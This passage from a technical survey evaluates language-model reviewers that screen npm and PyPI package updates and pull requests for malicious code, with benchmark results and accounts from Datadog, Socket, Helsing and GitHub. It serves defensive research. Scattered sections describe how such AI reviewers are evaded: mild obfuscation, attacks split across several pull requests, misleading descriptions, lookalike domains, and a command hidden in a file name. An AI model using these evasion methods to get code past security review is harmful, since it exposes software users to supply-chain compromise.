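GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini also raised some false alarms over changed dependencies, while GPT-4o raised none. That helps GPT-4o's precision, but it isn't clear whether GPT-4o would have flagged the added dependency in the axios attack, because only one of the 46 real attacks is listed as working through a package's dependencies.

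### How much the perfect recall means

The 209 malicious samples contain far fewer different attacks, because 163 are clones that run similar cryptocurrency-mining scripts and appear to come from one campaign. Of the other 46, 33 steal what people type into web forms, such as passwords and card numbers. Only two steal data from places like local files, so the test barely covers the theft of developers' credentials.

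Half of the real attacks were heavily obfuscated. The models often cited the obfuscation as a reason for suspicion, but their explanations of what the hidden code did were superficial. They also caught the other half, so obfuscation can't explain the whole result.

Another weakness is that the test reuses training data. The classifier that interprets the models' answers was trained on the answers for all 46 real attacks and 54 of the clones, which leaves only 109 clones as independent test cases. The overlap probably matters little for GPT-4o, because the classifier interpreted its answers almost perfectly in cross-validation, but it matters more for Gemini.

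The models may also have known about the attacks already. Of the 46 attacks, 41 came from the RogueOne study, published in April 2024, and *Test of Time* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash's knowledge extends to August 2024. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of common mistakes in security research with language models, recommends using only test data from after a model's training cutoff. Minifying the code makes it harder to recognize word for word, but it would normally leave an attacker's web address intact. MalTotal's scores fell only slightly on malware newer than its models, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the success here. Still, a perfect score on famous attacks is weak evidence of how many new ones the models would catch.

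Wyss and colleagues also found that mild obfuscation, which leaves code looking ordinary, can defeat all three models.

### Comparison with RogueOne

Wyss and colleagues also ran RogueOne, which flags new data flows between parts of a program, on the 46 real attacks and the 2,000 typical updates. It failed or timed out on 162 of them, which the researchers left out of its scores. RogueOne caught 39 of the remaining 44 attacks (89%) and wrongly flagged 124 of the remaining 1,840 typical updates (6.7%). In its developers' own tests, the false-positive rate was 4.7% on one collection and 5.2% on the other.

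GPT-4o therefore did better on both measures, partly because RogueOne reports only new flows between trust domains. In the original study, Sofaer and colleagues found that most of the attacks RogueOne missed were hidden in web-page code that already used the same functions for legitimate purposes, so the malicious code created no new flow. RogueOne's "Paranoid" setting caught 38 of 41 attacks in one collection but also flagged 40% of the harmless updates.

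A model that reads the code can detect that a form now sends card numbers to an unfamiliar address, even if the page could already read forms and contact servers. This is the model's clearest advantage in the study over scanners that compare versions, because the attack lies in how the code uses capabilities it already had. Wyss and colleagues, however, attribute RogueOne's misses in their own test to complex obfuscation and branching loops, which make data hard to trace.

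RogueOne was faster on most updates. When it finished without an error, its median time was 2.1 seconds, compared with 9.9 for GPT-4o, including the time to prepare the diff. But a few updates took it so long that its average was 66 seconds, compared with 20 for GPT-4o.

### The daily number of false alarms on npm

Wyss and colleagues cite an estimate that npm receives about 15 package updates a minute, or 21,600 a day. Nearly all are harmless, so the expected daily number of false alarms is roughly the false-positive rate times 21,600. Sofaer and colleagues report that a person usually needs no more than two minutes to dismiss a false alarm from RogueOne. The last column is based on two minutes per false alarm for every tool.

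| Reviewer | False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Hours of checking per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.4% | 86 | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.8% | 173 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.75% | 810 | 27 |
| RogueOne, developers' tests | 4.7% to 5.2% | about 1,000 to 1,100 | 34 to 37 |
| RogueOne, Wyss and colleagues' test | 6.7% | about 1,450 | 49 |

One person could handle a day's alarms from GPT-4o in a morning, while RogueOne's would occupy at least four people full time, seven days a week. GPT-4o would still raise about 2,600 false alarms a month. Hijackings are so rare that nearly all the alarms on established packages would be false.

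The figure of 86 is a rough estimate. With only eight false alarms in the test, GPT-4o's true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 0.8%, or about 40 to 170 false alarms a day. Half of the test updates also came from npm's most depended-upon packages, which make up a tiny part of the registry. On the randomly chosen packages the rate was 0.7%, which would mean about 150 false alarms a day. However, the researchers later counted about 1.1 million updates in 87 days, or nine a minute, and at that pace a rate of 0.4% would produce about 51 false alarms a day.

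With 30 processes running in parallel, the tool produced a condensed diff every 0.85 seconds on average, fast enough to keep up with 15 updates a minute, so computing power is not the main obstacle. At the prices of the time, GPT-4o input for the whole registry would have cost roughly $2,700 a day. A large company or the registry's operator could afford that, though a volunteer project probably could not.

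### Three months of live updates

From 23 October 2024 to 17 January 2025, Wyss and colleagues ran GPT-4o on npm updates as they appeared. They kept only packages with more than 100,000 weekly downloads, which account for 98.4% of all npm downloads. This reduced 1,117,856 updates to 29,880. They skipped the 72% that changed no code or scripts and the 2.6% whose condensed diffs were too long, and gave the model the remaining 7,661.

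GPT-4o flagged seven:

- Two versions of react-native-bootsplash contained obfuscated code that checks whether the user has paid for premium features.
- One version of cdk-assets included a test script that uploads a file to Amazon's storage service.
- Four versions of ruhend-scraper, which downloads videos from social media sites, consisted entirely of obfuscated code that made many network requests.

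The researchers found no explicitly malicious behavior in any of them. They counted the first three as false alarms but thought the scraper deserved a closer look, partly because it may break some websites' terms of service. Six of the seven flagged updates contained obfuscated code, which had also made many of the real attacks easy to spot.

Seven alarms in three months is a very light workload. Most of the reduction came from the filters, which removed more than 99% of updates before GPT-4o reviewed the rest. The run does not measure recall, because GPT-4o found no attacks and Wyss and colleagues do not report checking the updates it cleared.

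The filters could also hide attacks. The malicious axios releases changed only the manifest, so a system with these rules would apparently have skipped them. Wyss and colleagues argue that skipping such updates is safe because a dependency of a popular package will itself have enough downloads to pass the filter. That is reasonable for an established dependency, but a package attackers have just created may have almost no downloads when the first malicious release appears. A safer rule would send the model every update that adds a dependency, along with the dependency's code.

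### Preflight: comparing what two versions do

Reading changes becomes harder when an update arrives as a compiled program instead of source code. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025) had models summarize the differences between compiled versions. They added three kinds of malware to six open-source projects. Malicious functions scored an average of 3 points higher than harmless ones on the team's measure of how sensitive a function is. The team planted the malware itself, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on real attacks.

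Another approach is to run both versions and compare their behavior. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for Python packages and treats newly observed capabilities as its main signal. The tool checks whether an update is safe for one particular program, not whether the package is safe in general, so it first finds which of the package's functions that program uses.

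A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, then writes a short test that calls those functions. Fixed checks make sure that the test is valid and calls everything it should, and the model gets one chance to revise a rejected test. Preflight runs the test on both versions in isolation and records five things:

- network addresses the code tries to contact
- sensitive settings it reads, such as tokens
- files it writes permanently
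- other programs it starts
- the kinds of system call it makes, which are requests to the operating system

Like the version-comparing scanners, Preflight then reports whatever appears only in the new version, but it compares behavior observed during a run. Fixed rules label an update malicious if there are two or more critical findings, suspicious if there is one, and clean if there are none, unless a separate scan of the code finds something critical.

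The design also allowed a larger model, GPT-5.4, to help with the verdict, but in all five test cases the request exceeded the model's input limits, so the verdicts came from the fixed rules alone. The results are therefore evidence about comparing behavior and don't measure how well a language model judges intent.

| Program and package | Compared with an earlier version? | Critical findings | Verdict |
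|---|---|---|---|
| Program using LiteLLM as a client | Yes | 0 | Clean |
| Program using LiteLLM as a proxy server | Yes | 14 | Malicious |
| Program using Ultralytics | Yes | 6 | Malicious |
| Program using ctx | Yes | 3 | Malicious |
| Program using DurableTask | No | 3 | Malicious |

All four packages had been compromised in real attacks. The two LiteLLM rows use the same malicious release, but the client program never ran the affected code. The "clean" verdict is correct for that program as tested, but applying it to the package itself would be dangerous. If the program later started using the proxy server, it would need a new check.

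The DurableTask verdict is less well supported than it looks. Preflight had no suitable earlier version to compare with, and two of the three addresses it counted belonged to the isolated test environment. Without those two, the rules would have returned "suspicious". Preflight also missed some expected behavior in the LiteLLM proxy and ctx cases, including reads of sensitive settings, but it detected enough to flag both.

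Preflight flagged none of 100 harmless packages. That result is consistent with a true false-positive rate of almost 4%, so it can't show whether the tool would be practical for a whole registry. Jandali and colleagues also don't describe comparing these packages with their earlier versions, and that comparison would be needed to measure how often harmless updates trigger the main signal.

Calling the functions made a large difference. When Preflight only imported Ultralytics and ctx, it detected none of the expected malicious behavior and returned "clean" for both. This supports testing the functions a program uses, but not necessarily having a model write the tests, because Jandali and colleagues did not compare the model's tests with ones that a fixed program wrote using the same information.

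### Lily: new behavior that is also unusual

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) introduced Lily, which looks for backdoors in commits and releases without using a language model. Lily uses fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs, and records which types of system call each input causes.

Lily flags a change only if an input makes the new version produce a combination of system calls that is unusual for that version and that the old version does not produce on the same input. To determine what is usual, Lily runs the new version on inputs saved from earlier fuzzing. A legitimate new feature that appears during ordinary use therefore counts as normal, while a backdoor that responds only to a secret input counts as unusual.

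For example, in a real attack on the file-transfer program vsFTPd, the attackers' version opened a command shell with full privileges whenever someone logged in with a username containing ":)". When the fuzzer tries such a name, the program makes system calls that never occur together on the saved inputs, and the clean version doesn't make them either. Lily then traces the calls back to the changed code. The malicious release differed from the clean one by 1,407 lines, and Lily's report narrowed these to seven.

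The researchers tested Lily with 13 backdoors, three from real attacks and ten synthetic. Because fuzzing involves chance, they ran it 20 times on each change, for ten minutes per run. Lily detected the backdoor in 233 of 260 runs on commits (90%) and 828 of 1,000 runs on releases (83%). They also ran versions of Lily with only one of the two conditions, to see how each condition affected false alarms.

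| Condition for an alarm | False alarms on harmless commits | False alarms on harmless releases |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior is new | 10% | 58% |
| Behavior is unusual | 14% | 20% |
| Behavior is both new and unusual | 0.2% | 4.3% |

New behavior alone was a poor sign of an attack, especially in releases, which combine many commits. Flagging new behavior only when it was also unusual removed more than 90% of the false alarms, without using a model to interpret the code. Unusualness is only a rough proxy for intent, but it does distinguish a hidden function from one that ordinary users would encounter.

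The percentages are shares of runs, and repeated runs on the same change tend to give similar results. Forty of the 43 false alarms on releases came from two releases of the sound library libsndfile. The malicious releases also contained only 13 distinct backdoors, planted in different versions of the programs, so the 83% is less certain than it would be if the 1,000 runs were independent.

Lily can detect only what the fuzzer triggers. In a sample of 337 commits that changed code, fuzzing reached an average of about 32% of the lines it could have covered, mainly because the projects' fuzzing setups were incomplete. Kokkonis and colleagues found that coverage was nearly complete with modern setups, but many small npm packages presumably have no such setup. Lily also targets backdoors with secret triggers, whereas the recent npm worms stole credentials as soon as someone installed a package.

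## Tests on pull requests

A pull request gives a reviewer more information than two published versions of a package do. It has a title and description that state its purpose, it comes from a particular account, and the reviewer can search the surrounding repository. This information could help the reviewer judge intent, but some of it comes from the person whose intent is in doubt.

A pull request's stated purpose gives the reviewer something to compare the code with. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), which tests whether models notice that a commit message doesn't match the code, describes an attack on the npm package event-stream. A malicious commit added a dependency with a hidden backdoor that stole Bitcoin wallet keys, and nobody noticed for months. But reviewers can rely too much on the description. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a study of how well AI agents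 find ordinary bugs in pull requests, reports cases in which the agents trusted misleading descriptions.

*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten practitioners at an industry meeting found it very hard to determine intent from a single commit. They suggested also considering the contributor's history and signs such as unusual commit times. But models may not use such information well. In experiments by Shahriar and colleagues, cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), details about the author or an earlier verdict mainly changed how readily models flagged code, not how well they separated vulnerable code from safe code.

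The surrounding repository matters because the decisive evidence may be in code that the pull request doesn't change. In one real case, a pull request to an automation program let users resume a saved run by supplying its ID. An existing function that did not appear in the diff looked up the run without checking which project it belonged to, so a user in one project could resume another project's run.

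### Rejecting a pull request for the right reason

That case comes from MalPR-Bench, a benchmark that Chen, Wang and colleagues introduced in *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026). The benchmark has 89 malicious and 50 benign pull requests from 44 repositories in eight language families. A pull request counts as malicious if it introduces a security flaw or leaves one open, whatever its author intended.

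| Source of the cases | Malicious | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Past security fixes that left part of the flaw open | 33 | 6 |
| Published fixes with one new security check left out | 7 | 7 |
| Security checks from published fixes, removed again | 37 | 37 |
| Unknown flaws that the team found in real projects | 12 | 0 |

The benign pull requests each contain the complete fix for one of the malicious cases, so a reviewer that blocks anything related to security would do badly on them.

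The researchers separately score whether the reviewer blocks the pull request, whether it names the real flaw, and whether it supports that diagnosis with the right facts and locations in the repository. Under the strict count, a rejection succeeds only if it meets all three conditions. To name a flaw, the review must state which behavior is affected, which check is missing or broken, and what could happen as a result, so "authorization issue" is too vague.

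The researchers set the accepted answers for each case before grading began. Two language models then graded the reviews without information about which system had written each one. Two people settled the models' disagreements and checked some of the cases where they agreed.

In the automation case, the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked the pull request because of how the web page displayed a secret. This counts as a success if only the verdict matters, but a programmer who fixed only the reported problem and merged the change would have left the projects' saved runs exposed.

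### How PRGuard gathers evidence

The same team built PRGuard, a reviewer that separates gathering evidence from judging the change. Before the language model reads anything, a fixed program collects code connected to the changed functions, including the code that calls them and other code that performs the same sensitive operation. This order keeps the model's first guess from determining which evidence is available later. The model then describes how the change affects the program, without proposing a flaw, and marks as unknown anything the code doesn't settle.

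PRGuard next compares this description with a knowledge base of 21 kinds of flaw, which the team derived from 14 malicious cases that it left out of testing. A match can start a search for a particular kind of related code, such as a similar function that has the check the new code lacks. Such comparisons are important because a reviewer can't cite a line for a missing check and has to show that the check should be there.

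The model then proposes possible flaws, and a separate call to the model tests each one against the code. During this test, the model can request a few more definitions but can't switch to a different flaw. PRGuard then follows a fixed rule. It blocks the pull request if the evidence fully supports at least one flaw, comments if the evidence only partly supports one, and otherwise approves. The model writes the review after this decision and cannot change it. PRGuard never runs the submitted code. A review took a median of 79 to 167 seconds, depending on the model and the set of cases.

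The researchers ran PRGuard on 19 test cases and compared it with a version that read only the diff. The number of flaws that PRGuard both named and supported with evidence rose from 6 to 12 with GPT-5.5 and from 6 to 10 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The number it named, with or without evidence, rose less, from 13 to 14 and from 10 to 12. The code outside the diff therefore mostly helped PRGuard support its diagnoses. Without the knowledge base, PRGuard still supported 11 diagnoses with GPT-5.5 and 10 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the knowledge base probably contributed little.

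Letting an agent search the whole repository did not solve the problem either. The team gave a Codex agent three cases in which the evidence was in similar code with no direct link to the change. The agent blocked the pull request in four of six runs but never named the flaw.

### Scores under the loose and strict counts

The researchers tested PRGuard on all the cases they had not used to develop it. Because of cost and usage limits, they ran CodeRabbit on only 31 malicious pull requests: 19 from past incomplete fixes and the 12 newly discovered flaws. The 63 cases in the first two rows include those 19 but not the 12 new flaws.

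| Reviewer | Malicious cases | Blocked (loose count) | Named the flaw | Blocked with the right flaw and evidence (strict count) | Benign cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRGuard with GPT-5.5 | 63 | 43 (68%) | 54 (86%) | 41 (65%) | 5 of 50 |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek | 63 | 49 (78%) | 52 (83%) | 44 (70%) | 4 of 50 |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek | 31 | 22 (71%) | 22 (71%) | 19 (61%) | 0 of 6 |
| CodeRabbit | 31 | 24 (77%) | 16 (52%) | 16 (52%) | 0 of 6 |

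The strict count excludes eight of CodeRabbit's 24 rejections and three of PRGuard's 22. CodeRabbit had the most trouble with missing checks. It blocked 9 of the 14 pull requests with this kind of flaw but named the flaw in only 3. It named none of the seven flaws whose evidence lay outside the edited files. CodeQL's standard security rules applied to 21 of the 31 cases and identified none of the flaws.

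PRGuard's lead over CodeRabbit depends entirely on the 12 discoveries, however. The published scores can be split as follows:

| Reviewer | 19 incomplete fixes: loose | 19 incomplete fixes: strict | 12 discoveries: loose | 12 discoveries: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRGuard with DeepSeek | 12 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| CodeRabbit | 14 | 12 | 10 | 4 |

PRGuard with GPT-5.5 originally found those 12 flaws. The selection probably also favors the DeepSeek version, which ran separately but follows the same steps. On the other 19 cases, CodeRabbit did better under both counts. The comparison is good evidence that a reviewer can correctly reject a change while misdiagnosing the flaw, but it is poor evidence that PRGuard is the better reviewer.

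PRGuard's caution also lets some flawed changes through. With GPT-5.5, it identified the flaw in all 37 cases with a removed check but blocked only 26 of them, because it could not fully support the other diagnoses. It still reports such flaws in a comment, which a programmer may read. A second, critical reading may have hurt the rebuilt SocketAI's results in a similar way.

PRGuard wrongly blocked 8% or 10% of the benign pull requests, depending on the model. At 10,000 pull requests a week, that would mean 800 to 1,000 false rejections. The rate on ordinary changes could be much lower, because all of these benign cases are security fixes, which contain the kind of code that a security reviewer examines most closely. The sample is also small, and four errors in 50 are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 19%.

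PRGuard's decisions were not very stable. When the researchers reran it on 44 malicious cases, its decision whether to block changed in 8 cases with GPT-5.5 and in 11 with DeepSeek. A difference of two or three cases between reviewers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

The search for unknown flaws is a more practical test. The researchers narrowed about 890 past changes to about 80 that seemed worth investigating, and PRGuard blocked 19 of them. They confirmed 14 of the flaws by reading the code and demonstrated 12 with working tests. This is a useful yield, although the shortlist excluded changes that seemed unlikely to contain the kind of flaw they were looking for.

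### Changes that introduced real flaws

Most MalPR-Bench cases are reconstructed from later fixes. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead collected 265 real changes for *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, nearly all of which originally introduced a flaw. The changes come from nine large C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each reviewer received the diff, the commit message and the repository, and earned credit only for explaining the flaw's root cause.

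Recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 74% and 76%, too close to Grok for the test to separate them. All eight models together missed 23 flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. Counting any complaint about the right file as a success would have made recall look much higher.

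Tools designed for security reviews had mixed effects. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered the recall of GPT-5.6 sol by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because more reviews returned no findings. Anthropic's Defending Code raised the recall of Opus 5.5 by 7.7 points, at about ten times the cost. Yang and colleagues did not measure precision. They gave the models repaired versions of the changes, but checked only whether the models still reported the original flaw, not whether any other findings were valid.

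*PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested three reviewers running Claude Haiku 4.5 against attacks spread over several pull requests. The reviewers caught 50 to 60% of the attacks when they read the pull requests one at a time, but only 16 to 22% when they read the whole series together, which included 24 harmless pull requests.

### Planted flaws and added capabilities

These benchmarks mostly test whether reviewers can find security flaws, a different task from judging a new capability. A flaw lets someone misuse the program later. For example, a pull request that removes an ownership check can expose every customer's orders without giving the program any new network, process or secret access, so a scanner that lists added capabilities would report nothing. By contrast, if the address in `statusUrl` belongs to a thief, the two lines that send a token there contain no mistake, because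 they do what their author wanted.

None of the 89 malicious cases in MalPR-Bench tests whether a reviewer flags an added capability. The 33 incomplete fixes and the 44 missing or removed checks all leave the program without protection it should have had. Four of the 12 discoveries involve outgoing connections, but the scored problem is still a missing check, such as failing to verify a file server's identity. Some of the 89 changes may also add a capability, but Chen and colleagues classify the cases by type of flaw, so their tables don't show how many do. Yang and colleagues also score only security flaws, and the attacks in *PRWeaver* weaken protections such as authentication and authorization.

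The scores therefore don't measure recall for code that steals tokens or hides downloads. Such code might be easier to find, since the added call is visible in the diff, but deciding whether it is hostile means judging intent, which these tests don't require. A missing ownership check is a flaw whether or not someone left it out on purpose. The reviewer that Datadog runs on its own pull requests looks for intent to cause harm and is not meant to flag accidental vulnerabilities, so it should let through honest mistakes that PRGuard should block.

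The false rejections on MalPR-Bench also don't measure how often a reviewer would wrongly flag new capabilities, because the benchmark's benign cases are security fixes. A test of that would need many harmless pull requests that add capabilities, such as an update check or a login.

Two of the findings probably do apply to capabilities. A reviewer can block a pull request that steals a token but object to something other than the theft. Reviewers may also struggle when the danger depends on unchanged code, as when a pull request gives `statusUrl` a new value.

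The practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' report proposed showing reviewers a list of the capabilities that a change adds, such as file access, processes or network behavior. Nobody appears to have tested this with a language model on a large set of pull requests. The closest work is Kokkonis and colleagues' test of Lily, the backdoor detector based on fuzzing, which did not use a language model.

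Real attackers submit pull requests of this kind. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) describes an automated campaign in early 2026, called hackerbot-claw, that used pull requests to run commands and steal credentials. Its targets included two of Datadog's public repositories. Some of the affected projects automatically ran code from a pull request before anyone merged it, so a reviewer that only advised on whether to merge could have been too late. Robinson recommends that projects require a maintainer's approval before running code from outside contributors.

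## What operators of deployed reviewers report

Datadog has published the two most detailed accounts of a language-model reviewer in daily use. Its reviewer, BewAIre, has caught simulated attacks by hired testers, attempts by bug bounty hunters, and real attacks, including the hackerbot-claw campaign. Datadog also offers the pull-request reviewer to customers as a preview, so it has a reason to present good results, but the accounts include enough numbers to check some of its claims.

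### The first version of BewAIre

Lamb and colleagues started BewAIre at an internal hack day. For each pull request, the system extracts the diff, adds details such as the author and the type of repository, and asks a language model whether the change is malicious. If the answer is yes, Datadog's security engineers get an alert with the model's reasons. As Lamb and colleagues describe it, the system reviews pull requests after programmers have merged them, so an alert can limit the damage but can't keep the code out.

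The model's verdicts got worse on long diffs, so BewAIre splits these into chunks. It splits between files if possible, otherwise at the end of a line, and in the middle of a line only if it has to. The model judges each chunk separately, and BewAIre applies the most severe verdict to the whole pull request.

This rule keeps a large amount of harmless code from hiding a small malicious part. But as with SocketAI's separate files, each extra chunk adds another chance of a false alarm, and the model can't connect code in different chunks.

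Early prototypes of BewAIre had a false-positive rate of over 10%, and six months of work reportedly brought it below 0.03%. At nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, that is a drop from about 1,000 false alarms a week to about 3. The team described known false alarms in the prompt, excluded patterns it considered safe, such as demo environments, and added hundreds of labeled pull requests to its data. It also ran the tool in the background for several months while security staff checked every alert. Better prompts and data helped more than newer models. The exclusions may have lowered recall, because an attacker could make a change look like one of the excluded patterns.

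Lamb and colleagues list the 0.03% false-alarm rate among the results on a test set of "hundreds" of pull requests. It can't have come from that set alone, since one false alarm in 700 harmless changes would be 0.14%. Perhaps it comes from the live pull requests, where staff checked the alerts.

The same list gives an accuracy above 99.3% and a balanced accuracy above 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall, $r$, and the share of harmless items that the reviewer correctly clears, $1-f$:

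$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{r + (1-f)}{2}$$

With almost no false alarms, a balanced accuracy of 93.5% corresponds to a recall of about 87%, so BewAIre may have missed as many as one malicious change in eight. Ordinary accuracy can stay high despite such misses when most of the test set is harmless. In another Datadog collection, BewAIre caught every malicious commit linked to a known npm compromise, but the team had been testing the system against famous attacks, such as the one on Nx, while improving it.

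### A cheap filter and an investigator

Doutre and colleagues describe the second version, in which an inexpensive model first labels every change suspicious or benign. Only the suspicious changes go on to an agentic reviewer that runs on a stronger model.

The second reviewer can list earlier commits, open other files, look up the author's past contributions, and check dependencies against databases of known malware and vulnerabilities. It can also detect whether someone added suspicious code and then reverted it, which the final diff would not show.

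Datadog compared the two versions on 690 test diffs. The number of errors and missed attacks follows from the published accuracy and false alarms.

| Result on 690 diffs | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.4% | 99.86% |
| Errors | 18 | 1 |
| False alarms | 17 | 0 |
| Missed attacks | 1 | 1 |

The second stage removed all the false alarms but could not recover the attack that the filter had missed.

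Seventeen false alarms in at most 690 harmless diffs is a rate of at least 2.5%, far above the 0.03% in the earlier account. The two accounts don't form a single trend, because the test set probably contains many harmless changes that look risky, and the team had also made the filter more sensitive so that it would miss less. Zero false alarms in a sample of this size is still consistent with a true rate of about 0.5%, or 50 false alarms a week at Datadog.

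In one of the hackerbot-claw pull requests, the attacker had put a disguised command in the name of a new file. The command would download and run a program from an outside server. The filter decoded the command and flagged it. The investigator reached the same verdict, but also found that the author's account was seven days old and had no followers or profile information. That evidence didn't change the outcome, but it could when the code is ambiguous, although an attacker who has hijacked an established account would pass the same check.

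Datadog's filter had no tools to look anything up, so it accepted domains that resembled the company's own as legitimate. The team fixed this with an ordinary program that extracts every domain from a change and compares it with a list of misspellings and variants of Datadog's real domains. The program passes any match to the model to use in judging the change. A fixed rule suits this task because the company knows which domains it owns, whereas the model can only infer ownership from the name. The rule wouldn't help with imitations of other companies' domains or with an attacker's domain that doesn't imitate anyone's.

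### Reviewing whole packages

Packages were often too long for the investigator to read in full. Datadog tried several solutions and settled on giving the model an outline of the package, listing the files, their sizes and the locations of functions, and letting it choose which parts to open. On known malicious packages, this raised a combined measure of correct verdicts and completed runs from 94.1% to 95.2%. The increase is small and could be due to chance, but the outline also eliminated runtime errors and made reviews cheaper.

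The finished system detected 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages in Datadog's collection. Doutre and colleagues describe the false-positive rate as low but don't give a number. With 73 harmless packages for every malicious one, a rate of 0.1% would give a precision of 93%, while 1% would give 57%. Either rate could be called low, but the second would leave reviewers with ten times as many false alarms to check.

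The cost estimates are more complete. They assume that the filter clears 95% of packages, so the expected cost per package is the price of the filter plus 5% of the price of an investigation.

| Package size | Filter | Investigation, if needed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (5,000 tokens) | 1.6 cents | 17 cents | 2.5 cents |
| 90th percentile (87,000 tokens) | 3.8 cents | 68.6 cents | 7.2 cents |

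The estimate isn't very sensitive to the 95%. If the filter passed on twice as many packages, the median would rise to only 3.3 cents. Datadog also stores each verdict so it never pays for the same package twice, and for upgrades it can review just the newly added code.

### SocketAI and Helsing

Socket works on a much larger scale. Zahan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the company used SocketAI to evaluate about 17 million package versions per quarter, or roughly two per second, from npm, PyPI and the registries for Go and Java.

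The published test of SocketAI is weak evidence of its accuracy at this scale. Scanning 17 million versions a quarter at the average cost of the GPT-4 test would cost about $6 million, so the production system presumably uses cheaper models, a filter, or both. Even with GPT-4's false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 190 false alarms a day. Zahan and colleagues concede that accuracy in production is hard to measure. Nobody knows the true label of most packages, and registries often acknowledge a report without confirming that the package was malicious.

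Helsing, a European defense company, checks packages before its programmers may use them. Helsing's *AI-assisted vetting of software packages* describes several layers:

1. DistilBERT, a small language model that Helsing trained on malware samples, scans every package.
2. If it finds something, a large model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro examines the files.
3. If both consider the package malicious, a research agent gathers information about its popularity, maintenance and background.
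4. A security engineer makes the final decision.

Helsing tunes the models to flag packages readily and relies on people to dismiss the false alarms. But a package reaches an engineer only if both models flag it, which lowers recall somewhat. Helsing found that smaller open models raised too many false alarms to be the second layer.

Helsing's policy also reduces the need to judge intent. By default, the company forbids packages that send data to unverified systems, or that download and run code from unverified servers, whatever the reason. It accepts that most telemetry, which reports how people use a program, is harmless, but still wants to know about it. This is reasonable for a defense company that approves packages one by one, but a public registry could not ban every package that contacts a server.

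Helsing says the system greatly shortened its reviews and found packages that contained unwanted telemetry, loaded outside code, or had names that probably imitated other packages. It gives no accuracy figures and reports no confirmed malware. Its code samples are illustrations rather than real finds.

### AI review on GitHub

GitHub has brought AI review to far more programmers, but mainly to find mistakes. Its Copilot code review comments on pull requests and can read linked issues to check whether a change does what the project asked for. It had completed 60 million reviews by March 2026, according to GitHub's post *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots and began reviewing very large ones. In November, GitHub announced that the depth of a review would adapt to each change (*Copilot code review*,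 2026). The most thorough option now has eight agents read the same change and combines their findings, according to *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026).

A separate product, AI Scan, looks for security flaws in languages that CodeQL doesn't cover, such as PHP and shell scripts. GitHub launched these checks as a public preview in July, as GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026) describes. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, the product's documentation, sets out three limits that matter for catching attacks:

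- The findings are only advice and can't block a merge.
- AI Scan skips pull requests from forks, the usual route for changes by outsiders.
- It also skips pull requests from Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies.

An outsider's attack or a poisoned dependency could easily arrive by one of the two routes that AI Scan skips. Its categories also describe flaws rather than hostile intent. AI Scan might flag the lines that send a token to `statusUrl` as "sensitive data exposure", but that label describes carelessness, not theft. Even the supply-chain category covers weaknesses such as downloads without integrity checks, rather than malware itself.

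The published results count findings. GitHub's internal testing produced more than 170,000 findings in 30 days, with over 80% positive feedback from developers, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub just made it much harder to ship a vulnerable pull request*. *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports GitHub's claim, based on internal data, that it detected more than 200 million vulnerabilities between January and October 2026. These numbers show that people use the tools heavily, but positive feedback doesn't measure precision, and neither count measures how many flaws the tools missed.

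### Unknown misses and private test sets

Operators can measure their costs, count the reviewer's alarms and have staff check each one. They rely on test sets to measure recall, because measuring it on live code would mean checking the enormous number of changes that the reviewer cleared.

Datadog built its own collection of pull requests because no public one existed. The team adds new attacks and recent false alarms to it, and uses it both to improve the system and to produce the scores it reports. Such scores tend to overstate how well a system detects new attacks, and outsiders can't measure by how much because the test is private.

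Feedback from live use doesn't solve this either. Datadog's researchers check the packages that BewAIre flags and add them to the company's data. Helsing plans to train its small classifier on the verdicts of the later layers. Both methods provide examples of false alarms, but an attack that the first filter clears never reaches the people or models that could correct the mistake.

Some research teams have published more complete accounts of live use. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day run of a detector on 91,949 PyPI packages. Each day, it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised about 2 false alarms, for a precision of about 55%. The team released its code and data. Guo and colleagues reported 219 malicious packages that PyGuard found on PyPI over three months, and the registry confirmed and removed all of them. Neither run establishes recall, but the first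 has a known number of scanned packages, and the second has confirmation from an organization that wasn't selling the detector.

### Detection times in the 2026 attacks

Major attacks offer a partial check on recall, because the malicious releases eventually become known and operators can report whether and when their reviewers flagged them. Doutre and colleagues mention the attacks on axios, LiteLLM and Mistral, but give a detection time only for node-ipc, an npm package that attackers compromised in May 2026. BewAIre flagged it within 5 minutes, and Datadog told its customers less than 50 minutes after the release.

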